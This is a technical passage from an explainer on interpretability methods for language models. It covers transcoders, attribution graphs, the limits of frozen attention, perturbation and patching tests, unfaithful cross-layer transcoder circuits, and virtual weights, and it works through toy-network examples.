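Despite its name, the replacement score describes a local model, in which every feature keeps the activation it has on the original model's input. Suppose we give transcoder 2 in the toy network a feature with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and decoder weight 0.4. On the correct input of 3, it outputs 1.2, as the old version did. The graph's edges and the replacement score of 0.87 stay the same. But when both transcoders run unaided, the second receives 2.8 and now outputs 1.12 instead of 0.96, so the total shortfall drops from 0.74 to 0.58. The new transcoder does better because its slope of 0.4 is closer to the MLP's 0.5, but the replacement score doesn't reflect this improvement.

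The comparison of transcoders with pruned neurons by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that the two kinds of score can rank real dictionaries differently. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons alone had a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. With the trained linear map added, the ranking depended on the measure:

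| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The whole model's predictions after replacement | Neurons with the linear map beat transcoders |
| Reconstruction error | Each layer's output | Transcoders beat neurons with the linear map |
| Replacement score | The graph of a local model | Gemma Scope transcoders beat pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders don't |

The last row applies to the range that Shabalin and Piotrowski consider practical, about 10 to 100 active features per token. They used 30 short extracts from the Pile, so small differences may not mean much. Gemma Scope's transcoders use JumpReLU, but they were also trained differently from the TopK ones, so we can't tell from this result whether the activation function is responsible.

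Shabalin and Piotrowski group the replacement score with reconstruction error, since both measure how well features account for the MLPs' outputs. They group KL divergence and top-1 agreement separately, since these measure whether the replacement model as a whole behaves like the original. Their tests with a skip connection support their view that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behavior. Across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the transcoders' reconstruction error was between that of neurons with only the linear map and that of neurons with both the linear map and a skip connection. The skip connection improved reconstruction but not KL divergence.

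However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear maps on both reconstruction and KL divergence, for 10,000 steps, while transcoders usually learn from reconstruction alone. A correction trained on the final predictions may also learn to offset errors in other layers, as the end-to-end transcoders in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment appeared to do. It would be useful to give transcoders the same correction and test both versions with only some layers replaced.

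Lower KL divergence or reconstruction error doesn't always improve a graph's scores. Lindsey and colleagues lowered a replacement model's KL divergence with end-to-end training but saw no gain in its replacement score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares three dictionaries on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. A nested dictionary had slightly more error per token than a standard SAE (0.167 against 0.162), yet it had the best replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length. The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that an error affects a graph only to the extent that later features or the output respond to its direction, so a larger error can have less influence than a smaller one.

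### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with this prompt:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

When a prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", language models readily predict "Sally". Even a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs can do this with an induction head. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" includes the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Aunt" uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copy it to the output.

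When Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had edges from "Sally" features to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally". It didn't show why the model had picked "Sally" over any other earlier word. They concede that this might be a step backwards, because earlier methods could explain induction.

Suppose, for example, that a head at the final position gives "Sally" a weight of 0.9, and that copying "Sally" with full weight would add 2 to its logit, so the edge is 1.8. If the prompt had said "Uncle Sally", the head in the original model might give that position a weight of only 0.1, and the contribution would fall to 0.2. The local model keeps the weight at 0.9 even if the earlier "Aunt" changes. A researcher who removed the features for "Aunt" from the local model would see no change in this head's contribution, although in the original model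 those features are the reason for the prediction.

The replacement and completeness scores don't measure how much frozen attention leaves unexplained. An attention-only network has no MLPs to replace, so its graph has no error nodes. Both scores would be exactly 1, even though the graph would not explain how induction works. Similarly, in a larger model, an edge from "Sally" to the output counts as fully explained even though the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally".

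The graph for a multiple-choice question failed in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly answered B. In the graph, this answer came mainly from a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter itself. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

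Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that this part of the computation happens in the attention patterns, but stress that much of their account is conjecture. Another possibility is that the model attaches a shared tag to "B" and "1945", then uses the tag to attend directly to the letter.

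Induction follows a known pattern, so a researcher who recognizes it can fill in the missing step. In the multiple-choice case, the missing step is the one a researcher most wants to understand, and it is hard to guess from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and that in many other cases their graphs were "essentially useless". Their published successes therefore don't show how often the method would work on a random prompt.

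Smaller omissions occur in successful graphs too. In the graph for the acronym example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

One way to fill the gap is to explain the attention scores, the numbers that the softmax turns into attention weights. The score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is a dot product between a query, computed from the residual stream at $t$, and a key, computed from the stream at $s$. Both streams are sums of features and other terms. If we write only the features and leave normalization aside, the score is

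$$S_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at positions $t$ and $s$, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder vectors, and $m$ is the width of the head. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach as future work.

For the final "Aunt", the important pair might be a feature for "Aunt" on the query side and a feature for "the previous token was Aunt" at the position of "Sally". If their activations are 2 and 1.5 and the fixed part of the term is 1.2, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the score. If the only competing position has a score of 0, "Sally" receives an attention weight of 0.97, compared with 0.5 without the pair. An ordinary edge through the earlier attention head could then connect the key feature to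 the first "Aunt", adding the part of the explanation that the frozen graph omits.

The main difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 75-token prompt has 2,850 pairs of positions, so each head has more than 28 million feature pairs in total. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that looking at a single head could be misleading, since several heads may perform one function together.

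The softmax complicates the interpretation further because the attention weight on "Sally" also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A pair that raises every score by the same amount does not change the weights, however large its contribution. Researchers therefore need to find what raises the score of one position relative to the others.

Errors also matter more here because they can enter through both the query and the key. If features account for 90% of the relevant part of each, and these parts simply multiply, only 81% of the score comes from pairing a query feature with a key feature.

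Hanna and colleagues cite *Tracing attention computation* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025) as an attempt to recover the features that matter to attention by adding SAEs for attention or for the residual stream. An SAE on the residual stream has the advantage of describing everything a head reads at once, including what earlier heads have written. When Hanna and colleagues released their library in 2025, they said they still wanted to add attribution from attention patterns.

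### Replacing attention with sparse heads

Another approach is to replace attention itself with simpler units. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP. It uses thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at each position. Each head reads a single number from every position and writes in a single direction. For head $h$ with attention pattern $A^h$, the activation at position $t$ and the output are

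$$z_t^h = \sum_s A_{ts}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_s), \qquad \text{output}_t^h = z_t^h\, w_O^h.$$

The vectors $w_V^h$ and $w_O^h$ determine what the head reads and writes, respectively. Each term in the sum gives one source position's contribution to the activation, so a researcher can see what the head responded to and at which positions.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Lorsa and transcoders to study Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. The network represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Lin and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens and gave each attention layer as many Lorsa heads as the matching transcoder had features.

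Chess lets researchers check many features against exact rules. For example, one Lorsa head responds to squares the player's own knight can reach and attends to the knight. Every activation in the sample Lin and colleagues tested fitted this description, and the head was active on 61% of the squares that met it.

Three chess players also rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responds to the same thing, without knowing the feature's type. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa heads and 2.05 for MLP neurons. The raters didn't see where the Lorsa heads were attending, which probably made those heads harder to interpret. The ratings measure interpretability, not how accurately Lorsa reproduces the original attention. Shi and colleagues point out that the network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well.

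To address this, Lin and colleagues built their circuits from interventions. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the network normally, and measured the change in later features and in the probability of a move. Because nothing is frozen, the measured effects can include changes in attention patterns. However, each feature needs its own run, and the result is a total effect that doesn't separate changes in what the heads copy from changes in where they attend.

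In Lin and colleagues' main case study, White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They found attention features that carried information about the bishop on d3, which supports the queen's attack. They traced the low probability of the mating move to features that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around a pawn on g2. They support this explanation with interventions, but it covers only one position, so it doesn't show how often the network makes this kind of mistake.

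The Complete Replacement Models from OpenMOSS apply the same idea to language models, but replacing attention as well introduces new errors. In the 18-layer model, a ten-token prompt has 170 error vectors for the MLPs, and replacing attention in every layer would add another 180. A complete model could therefore have a lower replacement score than one that leaves attention alone, even if it explains more, because attention patterns are fixed inputs to the older graph and don't count against its score.

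Lorsa heads still have queries, keys and a softmax, so a researcher who wants linear edges has to freeze their attention patterns as well. This still leaves unexplained why a head attends to a position, but that should be easier to explain for a head with one narrow role than for an original head that may have many.

### Splitting the attention weights

VPD, the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, avoids training a substitute for attention because it splits the original attention matrices into simple parts. If the query matrix is a sum of terms $U_c V_c^\top$ and the key matrix is a sum of terms $U'_k V_k'^\top$, the attention score (before scaling) becomes

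$$\sum_c \sum_k (V_c \cdot h_t)\,(U_c \cdot U'_k)\,(V'_k \cdot h_s).$$

This is again a sum over pairs, but with far fewer pairs to examine. In the four-layer model, 205 parts were important at an average position. If these were spread evenly over the model's 24 matrices, each matrix would have eight or nine, giving roughly 70 pairs for each pair of positions in a layer. The middle factor, $U_c \cdot U'_k$, depends only on the weights, so a researcher can also look for strong connections without choosing a prompt.

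Bushnaq and colleagues found a query part in one layer that responds to certain forms of the verb "to be". It interacts with two key parts, and together with one of them it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This helps the model distinguish sentences such as "it is raining" and "there is a problem", where the subject has a purely grammatical role. They also decomposed heads' tendency to attend to the previous token, and a behavior that moves information from the previous syntactic boundary.

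The attention parts typically span several heads, which is an advantage over methods that study one head at a time, since the network may spread a single job over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that a related decomposition method had already identified induction heads, the mechanism missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph, in a transformer trained on a toy version of the task. But their own model has only 67 million parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the method can recover the reasoning behind an answer like "(B) 1945" in a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

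## Testing a local model by perturbing it

An attribution graph can be used to predict what would happen if part of the network changed. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, features for "Digital" strengthen features that promote the letter D. If the original network works the same way, suppressing its "Digital" features should weaken the D features and make "DAG" less likely. This test can reveal errors in the local replacement model that comparing outputs on the unmodified prompt can't, because the local model is built to match the original's output on that prompt.

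### What the error terms don't correct

Error terms are constants, so they correct a local model's values on one prompt but not its response when a value changes. For example, in the two-layer toy network, feature 1 contributes 0.8 to the first layer's output on an input of 2. To remove the feature from the original network, we subtract 0.8 from the first MLP's output and let the second MLP run as usual.

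| | Original network | Local model | Replacement model, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value before the change | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.76 |
| Stream after layer 1, without feature 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Added by layer 2 | 1.1 | 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.54 | 0 |
| Final value after the change | 3.3 | 2.74 | 2 |
| Drop caused by removing feature 1 | 1.2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The local model is exactly right before feature 1 is removed, but it overestimates the effect of the removal by as much as the unaided model does, because both use the same transcoders. The attribution graph's total of 1.76 for feature 1 is wrong in the same way. The direct part, 0.8, is correct, but the indirect part, 0.96, is 2.4 times the second MLP's real response of 0.4.

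### Constrained and iterative patching

To perturb a feature in the original network, a researcher changes the vectors the feature writes. This is simple for a PLT feature, which writes to one layer, but a CLT feature may write to a dozen. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding or subtracting the feature's vector at each of those layers as the network runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a CLT feature describes the toy network exactly. It writes 1 to the first layer's output and 0.5 to the second's, because the second MLP adds 0.5 in response to that 1. Removing the feature should therefore lower the final value by 1.5. But if we subtract 1 after the first layer, the second MLP already adds 0.5 less. If we also subtract the feature's 0.5 from the second layer's output, the final value drops by 2.

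Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance. The researcher chooses a range of layers and a multiplier $M$ for the feature's activation, where 0 removes the feature and −1 reverses its contribution. Writing $\tilde y^\ell$ for the MLP output during the test and $\tilde x^\ell$ for the MLP's input at that point,

$$\tilde y^\ell = \begin{cases} y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s d_s^\ell & \text{for layers in the range,}\\ \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(\tilde x^\ell) & \text{for later layers.}\end{cases}$$

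Within the layer range, each MLP output is set to its value from the normal run plus the change in what the feature writes. These MLPs can't respond to the perturbation, so its effects aren't counted twice. After the range, the original MLPs run as usual.

The range determines what the experiment tests. In the example above, patching only the first layer and patching both layers each give the correct drop of 1.5. If the CLT's feature incorrectly wrote 0.9 to the second layer instead of 0.5, patching both layers would give a drop of 1.9, repeating the CLT's mistake. Patching only the first layer would still give 1.5, because the original second MLP produces the response. A range that covers every layer would leave none of the original network's responses to test, but one that ends too early omits much of what a cross-layer feature writes.

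The attribution graph can help with this choice. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups of features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, then shrink once it included the layers that would have responded.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so a change in one feature can alter later ones. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting residual stream back into the original network. This captures indirect effects within the range, but only as the replacement model computes them, and errors can accumulate through repeated encoding and decoding. In the toy network, iterative patching over both layers gives a drop of 1.76, which matches the replacement model's drop but not the original network's.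 Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking graphs. The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so users need to check which method produced a result.

In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed at their original values in both the original network and the local model. If the original network's patterns could change, the comparison would include effects that the graph isn't meant to predict. But with the patterns fixed, the experiment can't detect a missing attention mechanism. In the "Aunt Sally" example, both models would still copy "Sally" without the features for the first "Aunt", so their results would match even though the graph omits the reason for the prediction.

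### Direct edges pass almost automatically

Suppose a graph shows that feature A strengthens feature B, which strengthens feature C, which promotes a token. A researcher suppresses A in the original network and finds that B weakens. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is almost guaranteed, so it is weaker evidence for the graph than it appears.

Suppressing A removes its decoder vector from the stream, and the researcher then measures B with the same encoder that set the edge's strength. The result is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the stream. In the toy network, removing feature 1 lowers the input to feature 2 by 0.8 in both models. The drop would be the same whatever the second MLP computes, and even if feature 2 corresponded to nothing in the original network.

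The effects on C and the token are the informative ones, because they depend on how the original MLPs respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues call these "knock-on effects". In the toy network, the knock-on effect is the change in what layer 2 adds. The graph predicts a drop of 0.96, but the drop in the original network is 0.4.

### How well graphs predict the effects of ablation

Ameisen and colleagues ran two large sets of ablations, each on 20 prompts. In the first, they removed one feature at a time with constrained patching, over various layer ranges, and measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the feature. A feature's total influence on the output, including indirect paths, predicted this divergence best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The indirect paths in the graphs therefore contain information about which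 features matter.

The second set tested influence between features. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature across a range of layers, from its own to two layers later. They then compared the graph's influence score for each pair of features with the relative change in the downstream feature's activation, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so pairs that ranked high on influence score generally also ranked high on ablation effect. In their example plots, few pairs had a high score and no effect, or a low score and a large effect.

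This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but the test is lenient in three ways. First, the correlation would be the same if every effect in the original network were half as large as predicted. Second, the influence score has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues used the absolute value of each change. A feature that strengthened its target would therefore count in the graph's favor even if the predicted effect was to weaken it. Third, some of the agreement is automatic, because features inside the patched range or just after it receive the direct effect regardless of what the original MLPs do. A separate correlation for pairs further apart would show how much of the 0.72 comes from knock-on effects.

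### How quickly the two models diverge

A stricter test applies the same perturbation to the local model and the original model, then compares the effects. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer network, perturbing one token position. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get the net change in each model. They then compared the two changes by cosine similarity, which measures only direction, and by normalized squared error, which also reflects size.

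"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" uses three kinds of perturbation: changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random vector to it. The paper describes changes to earlier features as the most realistic. A random vector may point in directions that the network hardly uses, while encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

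One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the local and original models had, on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is divided by the squared size of the original model's change, predicting no change would give an error of 1, and a change of the right size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give 0.4. These results are therefore what we would expect if the local model got the size roughly right and the direction somewhat wrong. For the 10-million-feature CLT, similarity in the next layer was between about 0.6 and 0.8 across the tested settings.

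The discrepancy grew considerably over later layers. Errors compound the same way in an unaided model, but here they start from a difference in response instead of a reconstruction error. In the toy network, a small rise in the input produces a change that is 20% too large after the first layer and 76% too large after the second. In the 18-layer model, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while the errors in its size could be "catastrophically detrimental". Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLPs' outputs better.

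Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause the errors in size. In the original network, normalization dampens large changes. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the divisor doubles too and cancels the change. The local model's divisor stays fixed, so it passes on twice the input. This would not explain why larger dictionaries do worse.

PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, so to compare it, Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by a constant proportion. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but errors grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLT model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from their shorter paths, which give errors fewer steps to build up.

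### Why the case studies still worked

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems inconsistent with their case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effects. The difference is largely explained by how little precision the case studies required. The researchers usually perturbed whole supernodes and checked only whether other supernodes and output tokens moved in the predicted direction. They also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. The graphs make far more detailed predictions, in principle covering the effect of any feature at any layer on any other. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

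The addition example illustrates this level of accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate groups of features for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 suppressed the last-digit features and left the size features mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model answered 98 instead of 95, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should produce a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the existence of two separate pathways, but the graph isn't a reliable guide to the model's answer.

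Experimenters also choose how strongly to intervene. Removing a feature often has little visible effect, so Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed its contribution and sometimes went further. In the acronym example, a multiplier of −1 on the "say _A" supernode barely changed the output, while −5 had a clear effect. They think such strong settings are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. For instance, the "say _A" supernode contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six.

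That may be true, but a researcher who can choose the multiplier can also make a poor model look accurate. In the toy network, the agreement between the two models depends heavily on how strongly we steer feature 1:

| Multiplier on feature 1 | Drop predicted by the graph's linear effects | Drop in the local model | Drop in the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 3.52 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
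| −2 | 5.28 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −4 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 6 |

At a multiplier of −2, the local model and the original agree exactly, even though their second layers respond quite differently. The local model's second feature has switched off, and the error this causes happens to cancel the error from its steep slope. All four rows would also pass a test that checked only direction. Agreement over a range of multipliers, including small ones, is therefore much better evidence than agreement at a single multiplier.

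Other researchers have adopted these habits. Hanna and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They multiplied the activations of "Texas" features by −4, set "California" features to 10 times the values they had on a similar prompt about Oakland, and patched layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They sensibly chose the layers so that all the changed features could take effect. The result shows that these features can control the answer, but at such strengths it is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. It would help to fix the layer range and multipliers before looking at the output, and to try the same settings on unrelated features.

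### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

A replacement model can also follow the wrong steps without making any errors at all, as the CLT did for the small Boolean network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. The researchers built this network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

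$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

When $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so the correct circuit is known, with the inputs determining $e$ through $h$, which determine $i$.

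The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values to both layers. A PLT trained on the same data also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but its second-layer feature read $e$ to $h$, as the real neuron does.

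The usual scores can't detect the CLT's mistake. When run on its own, the CLT gives the right answer on every possible input. Its error nodes are zero, so its replacement score is also perfect. The attribution graph shows the inputs activating a feature that produces the answer, with no intermediate step.

Some perturbations don't reveal the mistake either. Ignoring constant offsets, suppose one CLT feature writes 1 to each of $e$, $g$ and $i$. Removing it from the CLT takes all three values to 0. Constrained patching in the original's first layer takes $e$ and $g$ to 0, and the real second-layer neuron then outputs 0 as well, so the two models agree and the CLT passes the test. Finding the mistake requires a change between the layers. If we erase only $e$ from the stream, the original's $i$ falls to 0, while the CLT's stays at 1 because the first-layer feature has already written it. Perturbing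 the stream at intermediate layers, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their layer-by-layer comparison, can reveal errors that removing a graph's own features would not.

The CLT skips the second step because the sparsity penalty in its training objective mainly discourages active features, and adding a decoder to an already active feature increases the penalty only slightly. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of about 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each would have a combined length of 2. One proposed remedy is to penalize each decoder separately. A commenter on the online version of the study tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

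### Signs of the same problem in language models

The study compared CLTs and PLTs for GPT-2 Small, trained in the same way on 100 million tokens with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. We would expect this if early CLT features do work that later layers would otherwise do.

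*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-8B. Its CLT could divide 360 active features per token freely among 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. The paper says the high number in early layers is consistent with their features being able to write to later layers with little downside. However, the allocation peaked at layer 16, and over most of the network it followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The experiment also compared only CLTs, so it can't show how PLTs would have divided their features with the same freedom.

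For Gemma 2 2B, the unfaithfulness study built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts and added up the positive direct contributions to the most likely token. These contributions came fairly evenly from all layers with PLTs, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a CLT. The comparison is harder to interpret because different teams trained the CLT and the PLTs. Even a faithful CLT would also assign more credit to early layers whenever several layers really build up the same feature together.

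In the most detailed example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software license. In the PLT graph, the prediction comes from features for forms of the word "sell" and features that promote present-tense verbs in lists. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and connects the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers. A researcher would conclude from the PLT graph that the model combines general grammar with some memorized text, but from the CLT graph that it only memorized the license.

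The researchers tested the verb features on 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active where expected on 11 of the new prompts and on none of the controls, so they aren't specific to the license. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The suppression results are weaker than they look, because the features are in late layers and promote present-tense verbs directly, so suppressing them was almost bound to make those verbs less likely.

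None of this shows which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit. According to the study, Gemma may really look up the memorized text, in which case the intermediate step found with the PLTs would be an artifact. Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence against the CLTs. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on cross-layer decoders tended to be less similar to any neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This evidence is also indirect, since a feature that several layers compute together might not resemble any single neuron.

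### Whether new inputs would expose the difference

The Boolean study tested its CLT only on the 16 inputs used in training. A commenter suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, where the CLT and the original network should give different answers. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

Lange, who proposed the study's research question, agreed that the test was worth running but thought faithfulness required more than passing it. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but a description of how one model multiplies would be wrong about the other.

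The commenter's test would probably work on the Boolean network. If $a=2$ and the other inputs are −1, then $e=2$ and $i=1$, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table fitted to 16 cases to reproduce this result. Lange's example shows why such a test wouldn't be enough in general, but perturbation can distinguish the two multipliers. Changing a running total halfway through would affect the model that adds repeatedly, while the other model might have no such total. A perturbed stream is an unfamiliar input to a later layer, so perturbation extends the commenter's test to each step of the computation.

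### Training transcoders to respond correctly

PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a one-layer network that computes absolute values. When one data point was repeated often enough, a transcoder memorized it with a dedicated feature, although the network processes that point like any other. Jacobian matching, which penalizes the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, removed the memorized feature. In the two-layer toy network, Jacobian matching would push the second transcoder's slope from 1.2 towards the MLP's 0.5. With a slope of 0.5, the predicted effect of removing feature 1 would be the correct 1.2.

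Existing transcoders' Jacobians are far from matching those of the MLPs they replace. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder's Jacobian and its MLP's, and about 0.05 without the features that resemble single neurons. The ideal similarity is unclear and may be below 1, because Olah expects superposition to add small slopes to the original Jacobian that a good transcoder should ignore. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only slopes and did not intervene on the features, so their result doesn't show how far off the transcoder's predictions would be for a change of realistic size.

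## From one prompt to claims about all prompts

An attribution graph explains only one prediction, even if it passes every perturbation test. But researchers usually want to know how a network handles a whole class of prompts, such as all additions or all harmful requests. Some of what goes into a graph is the same for every prompt, and the rest changes.

### What stays fixed

In the two-layer toy network, feature 1 has a decoder weight of 0.8 and feature 2 has an encoder weight of 1. The connection between them therefore has a strength of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on every input, while the rest of the local model varies:

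| Input | Connection strength | Activation of feature 1 | Contribution to feature 2 | Activation of feature 2 | Error terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.44 and 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | −0.4 and −1.8 |

This fixed strength is the virtual weight, the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. For a CLT feature, Ameisen and colleagues first add up the decoder vectors it writes before the target reads the stream:

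$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

Dunefsky and colleagues describe the direct contribution of one feature to another as the product of the activation $a_s$, which depends on the input, and the virtual weight, which does not. Normalization adds a divisor that changes with the prompt, but this divisor scales all direct contributions to a given target equally. The effect of one SAE feature on another across an MLP can't be split this way. Averaging such effects over many inputs would give a general figure, but that figure would not describe any particular input.

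Researchers can learn what some features respond to without running a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which they call a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

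An edge in an attribution graph also includes contributions through attention. These vary with the prompt's attention weights, so only part of the edge's strength carries over to other prompts.

Ge and colleagues call the fixed part "edge invariance". They argue that if the main contributor to a feature is active on another input, we can largely expect the feature to activate again, unless new features suppress it. The toy network shows another exception, since on an input of 1.2, feature 1 is active but too weak to bring feature 2 above its threshold.

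Ge and colleagues found an example of suppression in a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. At two positions inside brackets, an opening-bracket feature contributed 104% and 103% of this feature's activation. At a third position, just after a nested pair had closed, it contributed 314%, and suppression, mostly from a closing-bracket feature, offset the excess. On average, about 84% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through one attention head, so the size of the contribution also depended on where that head attended.

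### Large weights that never matter

Interference is the main obstacle to reading a network's general algorithm from its virtual weights without studying individual prompts. It gives features large virtual weights to other features that they never affect in practice.

Superposition makes some interference unavoidable. Suppose a network stores three features in a two-dimensional stream, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. If a later layer reads each feature along its own direction, every feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own reader and −0.5 to the other two, though those two connections serve no purpose. A CLT can have millions of features in a stream with thousands of dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

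Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in two networks trained from different random seeds, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. In a harder version with 128 features and 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

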